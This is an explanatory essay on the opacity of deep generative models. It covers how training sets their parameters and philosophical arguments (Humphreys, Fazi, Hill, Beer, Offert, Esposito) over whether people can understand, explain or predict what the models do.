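# The opacity of deep generative models and whether people can understand what they do

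## How deep generative models absorb data, and what it means to call them opaque

A deep generative model is a neural network with many layers that produces new text, images or other data resembling the data it learned from. The most familiar kind is the large language model, which writes the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Another is the diffusion model, which many image generators use. Both store what they have learned in their parameters (or weights), the numbers that determine how the network transforms an input into an output. A large current model has billions or trillions of parameters, set by an automatic procedure rather than a person, using more data than anyone could read in a lifetime.

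Writers disagree about whether anyone understands what deep generative models do. Some hold that the models' workings are beyond human comprehension. Others think the opacity is partial, temporary or exaggerated, or that companies have partly chosen it. Judging between these views takes some knowledge of how the models are built, and the outline is not hard to follow. In *On the Challenges and Opportunities in Generative AI*, Manduchi, Pandey and colleagues (2024) describe "a relatively straightforward recipe" that combines a simple modelling objective, a network design that works, a very large dataset, and some correction from human feedback.

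### How training sets the parameters

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokeniser splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The splits depend on how often strings of letters occur together, so even the network's basic units are not the ones a reader would pick. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. In another of Keller and Eisenmann's examples, the vector for "bat" may start with traces of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose those of the animal if "baseball" appeared earlier in the text. After the last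 layer, the network estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

The parameters start at random values, so the early guesses are worthless. Training then runs through the same loop over and over:

1. The network reads a stretch of real text and, at each position, predicts the next token.
2. The training program measures the error. The usual measure is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that really came next. If p was 0.02, the error is 3.91; if the network was certain and right, it is zero.
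3. An algorithm called backpropagation works out, for every parameter, how steeply the error would change if that parameter alone rose a little. Call this slope g. The program then moves each parameter w slightly against its slope. In the simplest version the new value is w − ηg, where η is a small number that the engineers choose. After one such nudge the 0.02 might become 0.021.
4. The program fetches more text and starts again.

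DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese company, publishes its models' parameters, which makes them "open-weight" models. It trained the larger of its two V4 models, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens, in batches that grew to 94.4 million tokens (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The parameters are updated once per batch. If every batch had been full-sized, there would have been about 350,000 updates, but the real number is higher because the early batches were smaller.

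A diffusion model learns by the same loop, but it guesses noise. The training program adds random noise of a known strength to a picture, and the network estimates that noise. The error is the squared difference between the estimated noise and the added noise. Backpropagation and the small adjustments follow as before.

After this loop, a language model can continue text, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions followed well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people also rate the model's outputs, and another round of training makes the kinds they prefer more probable. DeepSeek-AI has reduced the human role. For tasks whose answers a program cannot easily check, its V4 model itself grades attempts against written criteria, with only a small set of human annotations, and training improves both its grading and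 its answers. The company also trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other areas, then trained a single student network to match the specialists' probabilities on text the student had produced. Much of what shaped the final parameters was therefore produced by networks, and people presumably read no more than a sample of it.

*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) distinguishes sharply between training, which is open to inspection (students in a first machine-learning course often program backpropagation themselves), and the trained network, which is not. The distinction is right, though training is a little less transparent than it suggests. Engineers know exactly what the procedure does at every step, but not always why it succeeds. DeepSeek-AI's engineers met sudden jumps in the error during training and found two tricks that stopped them,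 but they call the theoretical reason the tricks work an open question. Arcee AI, an American start-up, had a similar experience with its Trinity Large model. According to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*, the company was under time pressure and introduced its main fix for unstable training together with five other measures. The run stayed stable, but it is impossible to tell from that run alone which of the six measures were responsible.

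### What "continual reprocessing" can mean

A writer who describes a model as continually reprocessing everything it has read could mean any of three quite different activities, and the difference matters.

One is the training loop just described, in which each batch of text changes the parameters. The loop stops when training ends, and after that the model no longer has access to the training text, only to what its parameters retain. How much of the text they retain word for word has to be determined by experiment.

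A model also runs in a loop when it generates. In V4-Pro, every token passes through all 61 layers. The network then outputs probabilities for the next token, and the program picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, reusing stored intermediate results to save work. A reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 such rounds. If the model writes a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning text) before its answer, that text goes back in too. A diffusion model uses a similar loop, starting from pure noise. At each pass, the network estimates the noise in the image, and the program subtracts part of that estimate and returns the slightly cleaner image to the network. It often takes some tens of passes to produce a finished picture. In both cases, the parameters stay fixed while the data flowing through the network change at every pass.

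Developers can also train a finished model again, or train a successor on new data. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the French company Mistral trained its model for three extra weeks before releasing the weights, and that the model's scores in coding and cyber defence rose. New data can also be synthetic (machine-made). The Decoder puts the synthetic part of Trinity Large's training data at more than 8 trillion tokens. Training on uncurated machine-made text can degrade a model, a problem researchers call model collapse, so DeepSeek-AI filters mass-produced, automatically generated text out of its web data.

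Ordinary use usually doesn't change a model's parameters. When a chatbot appears to remember a user from last week, a separate program has generally stored some text and added it to the model's input. A company may keep conversations and train a later version on them, but that takes a separate decision and training run. Models that keep learning as people use them are a research aim. DeepSeek-AI lists such "online learning" among future paradigms, which implies that V4 does not do it.

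### One model in numbers

V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. Reading them at one per second, day and night, would take a person about 50,700 years. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 with 405 billion parameters, would take about 12,800 years. NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants* reports that a larger open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Reading V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens at five per second would take roughly 209,000 years, longer than reading its parameters.

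As a rule of thumb, processing a token requires one multiplication and one addition for every parameter in use. Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters on every token, so each generated token takes about 810 billion operations. V4-Pro is a "mixture of experts". Most of its layers contain one sub-network that always runs and 384 others, from which a small routing component selects six for each token. Only 49 billion parameters are used per token, which by the same rule means about 98 billion operations (leaving out some of the work of attention). At one operation a second, checking a single token by hand would still take about 3,100 years. This design also makes the model harder to study, since there are about 4.3 trillion ways to choose six sub-networks out of 384, and the choice can differ from token to token and from layer to layer.

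These figures alone don't show that generative models are beyond human understanding. A laptop playing a film also performs billions of operations a second, yet programmers understand the video player because other programmers designed it in parts, named the parts, and wrote down what each was for. They can ignore almost all the individual operations and lose nothing that matters. The size of a generative model does make it impossible to understand by following every step. Whether people can understand it in other ways depends on whether the network has parts that someone could find and name after training.

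### Why full access to the numbers is not yet an explanation

DeepSeek-AI's V4-Pro has open weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download it and record every activation, that is, every number the network computes on a given input. DeepSeek-AI also designed its software so that repeated runs match to the last bit, which lets an investigator replay a computation exactly. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) concedes at the outset that such networks are "fully transparent" in a straightforward mathematical sense.

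When a model correctly answers that 17 times 6 is 102, the record of the run contains each multiplication and addition that led to the answer. It does not show whether the network used a general method or retrieved a memorised string, which matters for predicting how well the model will do on 1,743 times 682. The part that handles multiplication is also hard to find, because the parts have no labels and a single neuron (one unit of the network) may serve several unrelated purposes at once.

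Keller and Eisenmann describe this using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical material that runs the procedure. For a language model, people understand the material well because it is ordinary computer hardware. They also know the code, a series of matrix multiplications, and they chose the training objective. Yet models show abilities that nobody predicted from the objective, the data and the design together. The code specifies only a general-purpose procedure, which would also run with random parameters. The procedure for multiplying, or for translating from Korean, is in the parameter values that training produced.

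The philosopher Paul Humphreys used an older illustration of the same gap, taken from the physicist Steven Weinberg. Weinberg wrote that if someone knew everything about water molecules and had a computer that could follow each one in a glass, the result would be a mountain of computer tape, and he asked how anyone would find turbulence or temperature in it. Physicists developed those two concepts without needing such a record. For most of what goes on inside a language model, researchers have not yet found the corresponding concepts, which may not exist.

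*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* concludes that it is not possible to know which algorithm a network implements, because the algorithm developed during training. That inference seems hasty. The algorithm's origin explains why there is no specification to look up, but it doesn't show that nobody could reconstruct one. Physiologists worked out what the heart does even though nobody designed it.

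An investigator with full access to a model can change a word in the input, or switch off part of the network, and see what happens to the output. Each experiment shows with certainty what happens in one case. But there are far too many possible inputs to try, and a real explanation would also cover the untried ones.

### Opaque to whom, and when

Philosophers writing about the opacity of these models mostly borrow the term "epistemic opacity" from work on computer simulations in science. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) defines it as a relation between a process, a person and a time. A process is opaque to person X at time t exactly when it has an epistemically relevant element that X does not know at t. An element is epistemically relevant, roughly, if it bears on whether and why one should accept the result.

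Opacity is defined relative to a person and a time, so the same model can be opaque to a user and less so to the engineer who built it. Opacity can also end. Humphreys acknowledges that a step in a simulation would stop being opaque if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists now have to solve numerically. Opacity can also return. If an engineer had worked something out about Mistral Large 4 before its three extra weeks of training, somebody would have to check it again afterwards.

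This definition depends heavily on the word "relevant". Humphreys points out that a step in a mathematical proof may be an essential part of the justification for one reader and too trivial to mention for another. A single unknown relevant element is enough to make something opaque, so on a strict reading, cars and central banks are opaque to nearly everybody. Calling a language model opaque in this sense is therefore not very informative until one specifies what the knowledge is for. Someone checking whether a translation is accurate can ask a bilingual friend and ignore all 1.6 trillion parameters, but predicting how the model will behave in an untested situation may require knowing a great deal about what the parameters do.

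Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, takes this practical view of opacity, treating it as ignorance that could be modeled as a trade-off between the value of an output and the effort of inspecting the steps behind it. He adds that human minds are often opaque to each other and to themselves in the same way. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) extends Humphreys's idea from simulations to deep networks and distinguishes trust in a method from scientific understanding, which are often conflated. Trust may be possible without understanding how the method works, if it has proved reliable. Scientific understanding is harder to achieve because an opaque model reveals little about why it returned one result rather than another.

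Humphreys also defined a stronger notion, essential opacity, for cases where an agent's nature makes it impossible for that agent to know everything relevant about a process. The philosophical arguments over generative models are largely about whether the models are opaque to people in this stronger sense.

### Where the opacity comes from

The sociologist Jenna Burrell asked instead what causes opacity. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) identified three sources of it in systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters and credit scoring. Companies and states keep their algorithms secret. Most people lack the technical training to read an algorithm even when they can see it. And machine learning optimises over a very large number of dimensions at once, which doesn't match how people reason, in a few steps and with categories that mean something to them.

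In *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, Schliesser complains mildly that Burrell never defines opacity, and he identifies the mismatch as a variant of Humphreys's notion. However, all of Burrell's sources produce opacity by Humphreys's definition, which requires only that knowledge be missing, for whatever reason. Her division adds a way to identify remedies. Disclosure removes secrecy and teaching corrects a lack of expertise, but a well-trained person with access to the weights still faces the mismatch. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) likewise observes that "black box" opacity in general affects experts as well as users.

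The mismatch is probably worse for generative models than for the systems Burrell studied. Manduchi and colleagues note that generative models produce outputs in very high-dimensional spaces, which is part of why existing interpretation methods often suit them badly. A spam filter produces a single classification, and a person can at least ask what caused it. To produce a 500-token reply, V4-Pro selects a token 500 times from a vocabulary of about 128,000, and each selection depends on the ones before it.

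"Veil of technical inscrutability" is a fair name for the mismatch, but a misleading one for secrecy or lack of expertise. Even for the mismatch, the metaphor is slightly off, because a veil hides something that would be plain without it, and nothing is hidden when the weights are open. "Inscrutability" here means opacity that comes from the system's own nature and would remain under full access, so evidence for it has to come from cases where secrecy and lack of expertise are absent.

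Fewer models come with a full account of their training data than the supply of open-weight models suggests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Anyone can inspect these models' parameters, but not the full details of what they were trained on. Withholding those details is at least partly a choice. The report's introduction mentions a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and released its weights, data and training code together.

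*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that technical opacity is real, but that those who deploy an algorithm decide how much of it there is, because they choose the algorithm. It adds that explainable alternatives often perform nearly as well, and that where they don't, deployers can still disclose useful information, such as a system's objectives or its training data. The point about alternatives fits credit scoring much better than chatbots, because nobody has an explainable program that writes prose or code as well as a large language model. The point about disclosure applies equally to chatbots. DeepSeek-AI could not at present explain what each of V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters does, but it could describe the model's 33 trillion training tokens in far more detail than the handful of broad categories it has published.

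## Philosophical arguments over whether people can conceive what the models do

Pessimists about whether people can understand generative models need Humphreys's stronger notion, essential opacity, in which the obstacle is the knower's own nature. No amount of disclosure or research will let people fully understand a model that is essentially opaque to human beings, whereas they may yet understand one that is merely opaque.

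People might be unable to understand a model's computation for two reasons. It may have too many steps for someone with a human memory and lifespan, or it may rely on concepts that no human mind could form, in which case living longer wouldn't help. The first limit is easy to demonstrate for a large language model. The second is much harder to establish, and most of the philosophical arguments are about it.

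### Four things "conceive" could mean

Writers who deny that people can conceive what the models do rarely specify what conceiving it would involve. It could mean any of four achievements:

- knowing the general principle, that is, how training sets the parameters and how the network uses them to turn an input into an output;
- explaining one output, by giving the reasons the model produced it rather than another, in terms that match what the model computed;
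- predicting behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried, other than by running the model to find out;
- holding the whole computation in mind, with every step in view.

In ordinary science, the ability to predict something is separate from the ability to explain it. Doctors could predict aspirin's effect on a fever about seventy years before anyone explained how the drug worked. Meteorologists know the principles behind the weather and can often explain yesterday's storm, but they can't predict next month's storms.

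Nobody will ever hold all of V4-Pro's computation in mind. In this sense the model is essentially opaque to everyone, but so is a laptop playing a film. The other three achievements would be impossible for the same reason only if every multiplication were relevant to them, which is usually not the case.

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* reports the philosopher John Zerilli's distinction between fathomable and intelligible models. A model is fathomable to the extent that a person can immediately grasp how it relates inputs to outputs, and it can be intelligible piece by piece without being fathomable. For example, a formula might add up ten thousand measurements, each multiplied by its own fixed weight. Nobody could picture the whole formula, but each weight has a plain meaning (how much the result rises when that measurement rises by one), and a patient person could answer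 any particular question about it. A deep network is harder to understand because its pieces have no such meanings.

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* gives the impossibility of knowing as Humphreys's basic definition of opacity, then applies that definition to deep networks in general. But the basic definition requires only that someone does not know, and showing that they cannot know takes a further argument.

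### Fazi's argument from incommensurability

Fazi (2021), in *Beyond Human*, offers one. M. Beatrice Fazi is a philosopher of computation at the University of Sussex, and her opening example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It started from random moves and saw no human games. What interests her is less that it reached a superhuman standard than that it played differently from a person. Her argument can be set out like this:

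1. A deep network forms its own internal representations from raw data. Programmers don't supply them.
2. Those representations are ones that a human being would not, and could not, have formed.
3. Two parties can share an abstraction only if they have some common experience behind it.
4. Humans and computing machines have no common experience.
5. Human and machine abstractions are therefore incommensurable: no common standard exists for measuring one against the other.
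6. Attempts to explain a network by translating its abstractions into human terms may therefore find that there is nothing to translate.

"Incommensurable" comes from Greek mathematics, where it described two lengths with no common unit. In 1962 Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend borrowed it for successive scientific theories whose vocabularies and methods don't match. Fazi illustrates the idea with a handwritten zero. A person might recognise it as an upright oval, while a network trained on thousands of scans detects patterns of darker and lighter pixels in grids of numbers. In her view, the network's resulting "concept" of zero is entirely computational.

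Fazi's claim is more interesting than a complaint about size, because even a network of fifty neurons could be incommensurable with human thought in her sense, and publishing its weights wouldn't change that. If she is right, people mainly lose the ability to explain single outputs. They can still understand the general principle of how the models work, which she describes accurately herself. They might also still be able to predict what a model will do, because people can learn what a thing tends to do without sharing its concepts, as doctors did with aspirin.

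Fazi gives little support for the premise on which the argument mostly depends, that people could not have formed the network's representations. People might be able to grasp a certain pattern of pixels once someone pointed it out, even if nobody would have thought of it unaided. Very few people could have invented calculus, but schools teach it to teenagers. Experimenters can test whether people can learn concepts produced by a machine.

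The requirement of common experience also looks too strong. Zoologists do not know what it is like to find a moth by sonar, but they have measured the pitch and timing of bats' calls and can explain how a bat locates its prey. Mathematicians know that a four-dimensional cube has sixteen corners, though none has ever seen one. In both cases a mathematical description provides the common standard that experience cannot, and a network's representations are already mathematical objects. Fazi anticipates part of this reply. She thinks that merely writing out the calculation would hardly count as meaningful understanding, and she is surely right. But most scientific explanation offers more than raw numbers without depending on a shared way of life.

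Fazi also concedes more than her closing lines suggest. She says several times that the machines' abstractions are beyond human expression "at present". She also adopts Kuhn's distinction between translating a term and interpreting it. Under this distinction, people can still come to understand a word that has no equivalent in their own language, as English speakers often do by learning how others use it. On this reading, her argument counts against a glossary that pairs every machine feature with a human word, but it doesn't rule out slower kinds of understanding.

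### Whether a language model shares its users' world

AlphaGo Zero is close to the best possible example for Fazi's argument, because it learned from no human data. Language models learn from text written by people and, increasingly, from text generated by other models that learned from people, so their concepts should be less foreign to people.

The computer scientist and philosopher Robin Hill drew this contrast in a 2023 column in Communications of the ACM. Her example is word vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for words. In some systems, subtracting the vector for "male" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "female" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". Many people found this striking, but Hill asks how it could have been otherwise, since the vectors came from texts in which people had already drawn those distinctions. Nothing comparable leads a network trained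 on patterns of light to divide the world as people do.

The philosopher Donald Davidson raised another objection to incommensurability in 1974. He argued that nobody can recognise something as a language without already understanding part of it, so the idea of a wholly untranslatable language makes no sense. The media theorist Shane Denson has applied this argument to chatbots. When people call a chatbot's false statement a "hallucination", they assume that the statement was about their own world and was wrong about it.

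Fazi, in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, answers that the error exists only for the reader. The network continues a text with probable tokens, and a false continuation is as normal for it as a true one. She argues that people and models exchange tokens, but not necessarily meanings. The model has an internally coherent "world within", made of relations between its own representations. She adds that she never meant to rule out comparing human and machine thought, and calls the comparison "difficult but necessary".

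People judge a hallucination by human standards, but they judge a thermometer that reads 30 degrees in the snow the same way, and nobody concludes that its mercury inhabits a separate world. A thermometer is useful because its mercury rises and falls with the temperature outside. Whether the activations inside a language model vary with cities, illnesses or grammatical subjects is likewise a question of fact, and neither Davidson's principle nor Fazi's can settle it in advance.

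### Hill's white box, and what it leaves out

Hill mainly argues against Matt Welsh, a computer scientist who had written in the same magazine that nobody understands how large AI models work. Hill replies that people know exactly how deep learning works, and that the network is a "complex data-gobbling number-crunching white box". In Hill's view, it looks mysterious only because people try and fail to fit its contents into familiar concepts.

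Hill imagines an image classifier that has learned to recognise dogs. Its users are puzzled to find no part of the network that corresponds to a wet nose or a furry coat, but Hill sees no reason why there should be one. People may not even know which features they use themselves. Perhaps they recognise a dog by its gait or the tilt of its head, and only talk about noses afterwards. Human categories have also often been wrong. Physicians once explained personality by blood, phlegm and two kinds of bile, and nobody would expect to find those four quantities inside a modern network.

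Hill and Fazi agree that a network need not use human concepts. Fazi thinks this creates a deep problem about explanation, but Hill thinks people were wrong to expect that kind of understanding.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel's account of transparency shows the limit of Hill's reply. Creel separates knowledge of the algorithm a system follows, knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm, and knowledge of what happened in a particular run. An engineer could have all three for a pocket calculator: the rule for long multiplication, the program that carries it out, and a log of what the chip did during a particular calculation. For an open-weight language model, an engineer can have an excellent log but doesn't know the algorithm the network learned, and so can't explain how the weights carry it out.

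Hill's "white box" refers to the log and the general principle. Neither lets people explain why the classifier called a particular husky a wolf, or predict what it will do with a photograph of a fox. So her reply refutes Welsh's remark if he meant that the mechanism is unknown, but not if he meant that people can't explain what the classifier does.

Her argument doesn't support her further claim that the search for meaningful parts is "misguided". She has shown that nobody is entitled to assume in advance that the network has a part for wet noses. But a search can be worthwhile without that assumption, just as it was worth looking for a planet beyond Uranus when nobody in 1840 was entitled to assume there was one.

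### Beer's argument from history

The sociologist David Beer read the history of neural networks and concluded that there is "a good chance" that people will understand AI less as it affects them more. His essay first appeared in The Conversation as *AI will soon become impossible for humans to comprehend*. The BBC published it in April 2023 as "Why humans will never understand AI", which is a stronger claim than Beer makes in the original.

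Beer begins in London in 1956, when the young mathematician Jack Cowan went to see a "learning machine" that Wilfred Taylor had soldered together by hand. Taylor couldn't explain how it worked, and Cowan came to think that Taylor didn't know. Some forty years later, Cowan said the published papers still didn't make it clear. Beer finds the same lack of understanding in the next generation. David Rumelhart, one of the psychologists who revived neural networks in the 1980s, remembered tinkering endlessly with computer models without understanding "why they worked or why they didn't work".

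Beer argues that the field has pursued unknowability from the start. Its founders modelled their work on the brain, which nobody then understood, and dreamed of systems that would organise themselves without instruction. In that culture, in his view, people came to regard more opaque systems as more advanced.

The anecdotes do show that people have built neural networks before understanding them. That is common in engineering, and understanding can come later. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for a century before anyone had a theory of heat engines. Rumelhart's own work also fits poorly with Beer's argument. According to a passage quoted by Fazi, he and two colleagues reported in *Nature* in 1986 that the hidden units of their trained networks came to represent important features of the task, which was a start on explaining the networks.

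Some of the supposed mystery also comes only from the vocabulary. A "hidden layer" is a layer between the input and the output, and an engineer can print every number in it. A network also isn't as mysterious as the brain just because it is loosely modelled on one. The historian Matthew Cobb, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), dismisses the 1940s picture of nerve cells on which these networks are based as "complete rubbish", because real nervous systems aren't wired that way.

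Beer's point about priorities is better. If companies earn more from capable systems than from comprehensible ones, knowledge of how the systems work may well fall behind, and explanation and prediction will suffer in practice. He quotes the sociologist Harry Collins, who says that a neural network's workings can remain mysterious "without huge effort", which implies that a huge effort might succeed. People decide how much effort to make, so this claim differs from one about human nature.

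### Offert's argument about invented detail

Offert (2021), in *Latent Deep Space*, looks at what happens when scientists use generative models as instruments. Fabian Offert writes about generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading kind of image generator before diffusion models. A GAN consists of two networks in competition. The generator turns a list of random numbers z, perhaps 512 of them, into a picture G(z). The discriminator receives a picture x and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is real. Training adjusts both networks using the average of one quantity over many pictures:

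ln D(x) + ln(1 − D(G(z)))

Training adjusts the discriminator's parameters to raise the sum and the generator's to lower it. If the discriminator gives a real photograph a 0.9 probability of being real and a generated one 0.2, the sum is ln 0.9 + ln(1 − 0.2), or about −0.33. If the generator improves until the discriminator can do no better than 0.5 for both, the sum falls to about −1.39.

Astronomers have used GANs to sharpen blurred pictures of galaxies. This is an inverse problem, which means working back from an observation to its causes, and the observation often doesn't contain enough information to do that. Suppose a telescope blurs two neighbouring points together and records only their total brightness, 10. The originals may have been 5 and 5, or 9 and 1, and the right pair can't be determined from the total alone. A GAN still gives an answer because it has learned from its training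 pictures what galaxies usually look like.

Offert calls the result epistemically as well as technically opaque. It is technically opaque because it is hard to say how the network computed the picture, and epistemically opaque because a viewer can't tell which details came from the telescope and which from the training data. A GAN replaces recognizable noise with plausible detail, and nothing in the picture shows when that detail is wrong. Schawinski and colleagues, the astronomers who developed the galaxy method, warned in 2017 that it fails on rare objects, which are the ones an astronomer would most like to discover.

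His medical example is more alarming. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained a GAN to convert one type of brain scan into another, and deliberately put too many or too few scans with tumours into one of the training sets. The converted scans then showed tumours in healthy patients or left out tumours that sick patients had.

This argument holds even if the mechanism is fully understood. Offert can explain why the network invents detail, but even someone who understood every parameter could not recover information that the telescope never recorded. The argument casts doubt on one part of explaining a single output, which is saying what facts about the world the output is based on. It also applies to diffusion models, which produce a picture whatever noise they start from, and to chatbots, which produce fluent text whether or not the training data contained the answer.

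Offert overstates his case when he writes that to look at galaxies with a GAN is to look only at what the network has learned. The blurred photograph is one of the network's inputs, and a different photograph gives a different result. The failures can also be detected. Schawinski and colleagues measured their method's accuracy by blurring pictures whose sharp versions they already had, and Cohen and colleagues exposed the false tumours by controlling the training data. A set of test cases with known answers can reveal failures that may not be visible in a single picture.

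### Evidence about the world, and checks from outside

These cases fit the philosopher Emily Sullivan's view that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a deep network is a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to model, rather than the network's complexity. Dermatologists already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to disease, so they can learn something from the success of a network that sorts photographs of moles into harmless and cancerous, even if they can't follow how it works. A network meant to detect criminal tendencies from faces would have no such evidence behind it, and making its computation perfectly transparent would not supply any.

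All four achievements concern the model itself, whereas Sullivan writes about using a model to understand the world. That can succeed or fail more or less independently of the four achievements.

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Eamon Duede makes a similar argument about knowledge. Philosophers of science have long distinguished the context of discovery, in which someone arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, in which others test it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, and others can test the idea without examining the dream. Duede argues that an opaque network can also serve as a source of ideas, and he illustrates this with an example from knot theory.

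Mathematicians describe a knot by its geometry and also by algebraic quantities, one of which is a number called the signature. They suspected that the two were connected but did not know how, so they trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric measurements. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They then tested how sensitive the network's error was to each measurement and found it was most sensitive to three: the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation μ, and the longitudinal translation λ. They used these to define a new property, the "natural slope", which is the real part of λ/μ, and conjectured how it was related to the signature. They then needed an ordinary proof, which would hold whether or not anyone understood the network.

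This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that opaque models make good science impossible, but it has two limits. First, the researchers didn't treat the network as completely opaque. Finding the three important measurements was a modest piece of explanation, and without it the mathematicians would have known only that some connection probably existed. Second, the reply works only where the output can be checked independently, as when someone checks a proof line by line or a programmer runs a program that a chatbot wrote. Duede accepts that opacity is a real problem when the output is itself the finding or the basis of a medical decision, and he gives protein-structure prediction as an example of an output that scientists treat as a finding.

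Schwartz (2022), in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, notes that many scientists distrust AI even when its predictions prove correct, and questions whether they need to understand it. They may not need to when somebody will soon test the prediction anyway. A patient choosing a treatment is in a different position, because they have to decide before the prediction is tested.

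### Esposito's case for communication without insight

The sociologist Elena Esposito would drop the comparison between human and machine minds. Her *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* relies on Niklas Luhmann's theory of communication, in which two people can communicate successfully without ending up with the same thought. Readers of an article never gain access to its author's mind and need only use the words to produce thoughts of their own. An algorithm that understands nothing can therefore take part in communication, provided that people can make something informative out of its output. Esposito points out that machine translation improved once programmers stopped teaching computers grammar and let them find regularities in large collections of multilingual text.

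Esposito rejects the premise Fazi's argument most depends on, that successful communication requires shared experience. If Esposito is right, people can use generative models well without explaining individual outputs, let alone following whole computations.

The weakness of this view is that readers can also make something informative out of false text. Esposito herself asks how people are to control the results of systems that work so differently from human minds. In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary clinic that scores patients with chest pain. It gives 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised level of the protein troponin and 0.5 for being over 65, and subtracts 1 if there is clearly some other cause. Patients with 2 or more points see a heart specialist the same day. A patient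 over 65 with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points. If a blood test then shows raised troponin, the score rises to 2.5, and everybody in the clinic can see why the decision changed.

The clinic then adds a chatbot that gives fluent reasons for its advice. When staff ask what would happen if only the troponin result were different, it replies that this depends on the overall picture, so they can't find out what would change its recommendation. If usable communication is to replace insight into the mechanism, it has to let people reliably predict how the system will respond to changes they make, at least over the small range of changes that matter to them.

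### Whether researchers find a model's concepts or supply them

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's internal computation, seems to offer a way to test Fazi's claim. Finding a concept of Texas inside a language model, for example, would suggest that the model's abstractions are not very foreign to people. Pafla and colleagues object that researchers may have supplied that concept themselves.

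Pafla and colleagues use a case study from the AI company Anthropic, which studied how its model Claude completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Anthropic's researchers used a second, simpler network to break the model's activity into features, then traced which features influenced which others. Many features made little sense individually, so the researchers grouped them by hand into "supernodes" with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". According to Pafla and colleagues, this produced an interpretable diagram for only about 35% of prompts. They repeat the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's warning about "inscription errors", in which people build their own categories into the description of a system and then mistake them for discoveries.

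The warning is fair, and it applies most to the step in which researchers group features by hand. But a label that people chose can still refer to something that has effects of its own. People named both Orion and Jupiter. Orion is a pattern that exists only for viewers near the Earth, because its stars lie at very different distances, whereas Jupiter holds dozens of moons in orbit and would do so under any name. Researchers can test which of the two a supernode resembles by intervening on it. If "Texas" existed only in the researchers' interpretation, suppressing those features should have no particular effect on the answer "Austin". Anthropic's method includes tests of this kind.

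A successful test shows that the group of features helps produce the answer, but not that "Texas" is exactly the right description. The same features might also respond to cowboy films, and a different grouping might have predicted the results just as well. Researchers could reduce the risk by settling on their groupings before testing them on new prompts, or by having a second team group the features independently.

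The low success rate may be slight evidence in the method's favour. People easily see faces in clouds, so a procedure that only reflected its users' expectations would presumably produce a satisfying diagram more than a third of the time. The failures might also just reflect crude tools. On this argument, interpretability seems to find some of the model's own structure and describe it in human terms, and only experiments can show how well the descriptions fit that structure.

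Pafla and colleagues also make the more radical claim that what needs explaining comes into being as people act together, so looking inside the model means looking in the wrong place. This seems right for clinic staff, who need a rule they can act on and would get little from a diagram of features. It is much less convincing for someone who has to judge whether a model will recommend a fatal dose when a question is oddly worded, because the answer depends on the parameters even if nobody has asked the question yet. Pafla and colleagues accept that many methods of explanation work for experts with well-defined tasks. Their claim therefore casts doubt on explanations of single outputs for everyday users, but has little bearing on the prospects for experts.

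### Brains and simulations

People routinely rely on things whose steps they can't follow. Passengers trust pilots without following what happens in their brains, and weather forecasters use simulations without checking each operation. If this is reasonable, then being unable to hold a whole computation in mind can't by itself be a reason to reject generative models.

The comparison with brains fails in two ways, one making models harder to understand and the other making them easier. Passengers know a great deal about pilots because both are human. They know that pilots get tired and want to survive the flight, and that someone who can land in a crosswind can almost certainly read a map. Flying examiners rely on this sort of knowledge when they test a few skills and infer the rest. Nobody has comparable knowledge of language models, which may pass a hard test and then fail an easier one.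 But networks are far easier to study than brains, because researchers can switch off part of a network, rerun the same input and then restore the part undamaged, which no neuroscientist can do with a living person's brain.

An older article in Scientific American describes researchers doing "the equivalent of neuroscience" on networks. It also quotes a scientist who expects that explaining things to people will at some point be, for computers, "like explaining Shakespeare to a dog". The comparison assumes what it needs to prove, that computers' ideas will be as far beyond people as Shakespeare is beyond dogs. People extend what they can think about with writing and mathematics, which dogs lack, and have used both to make sense of things nobody can picture, such as quantum mechanics.

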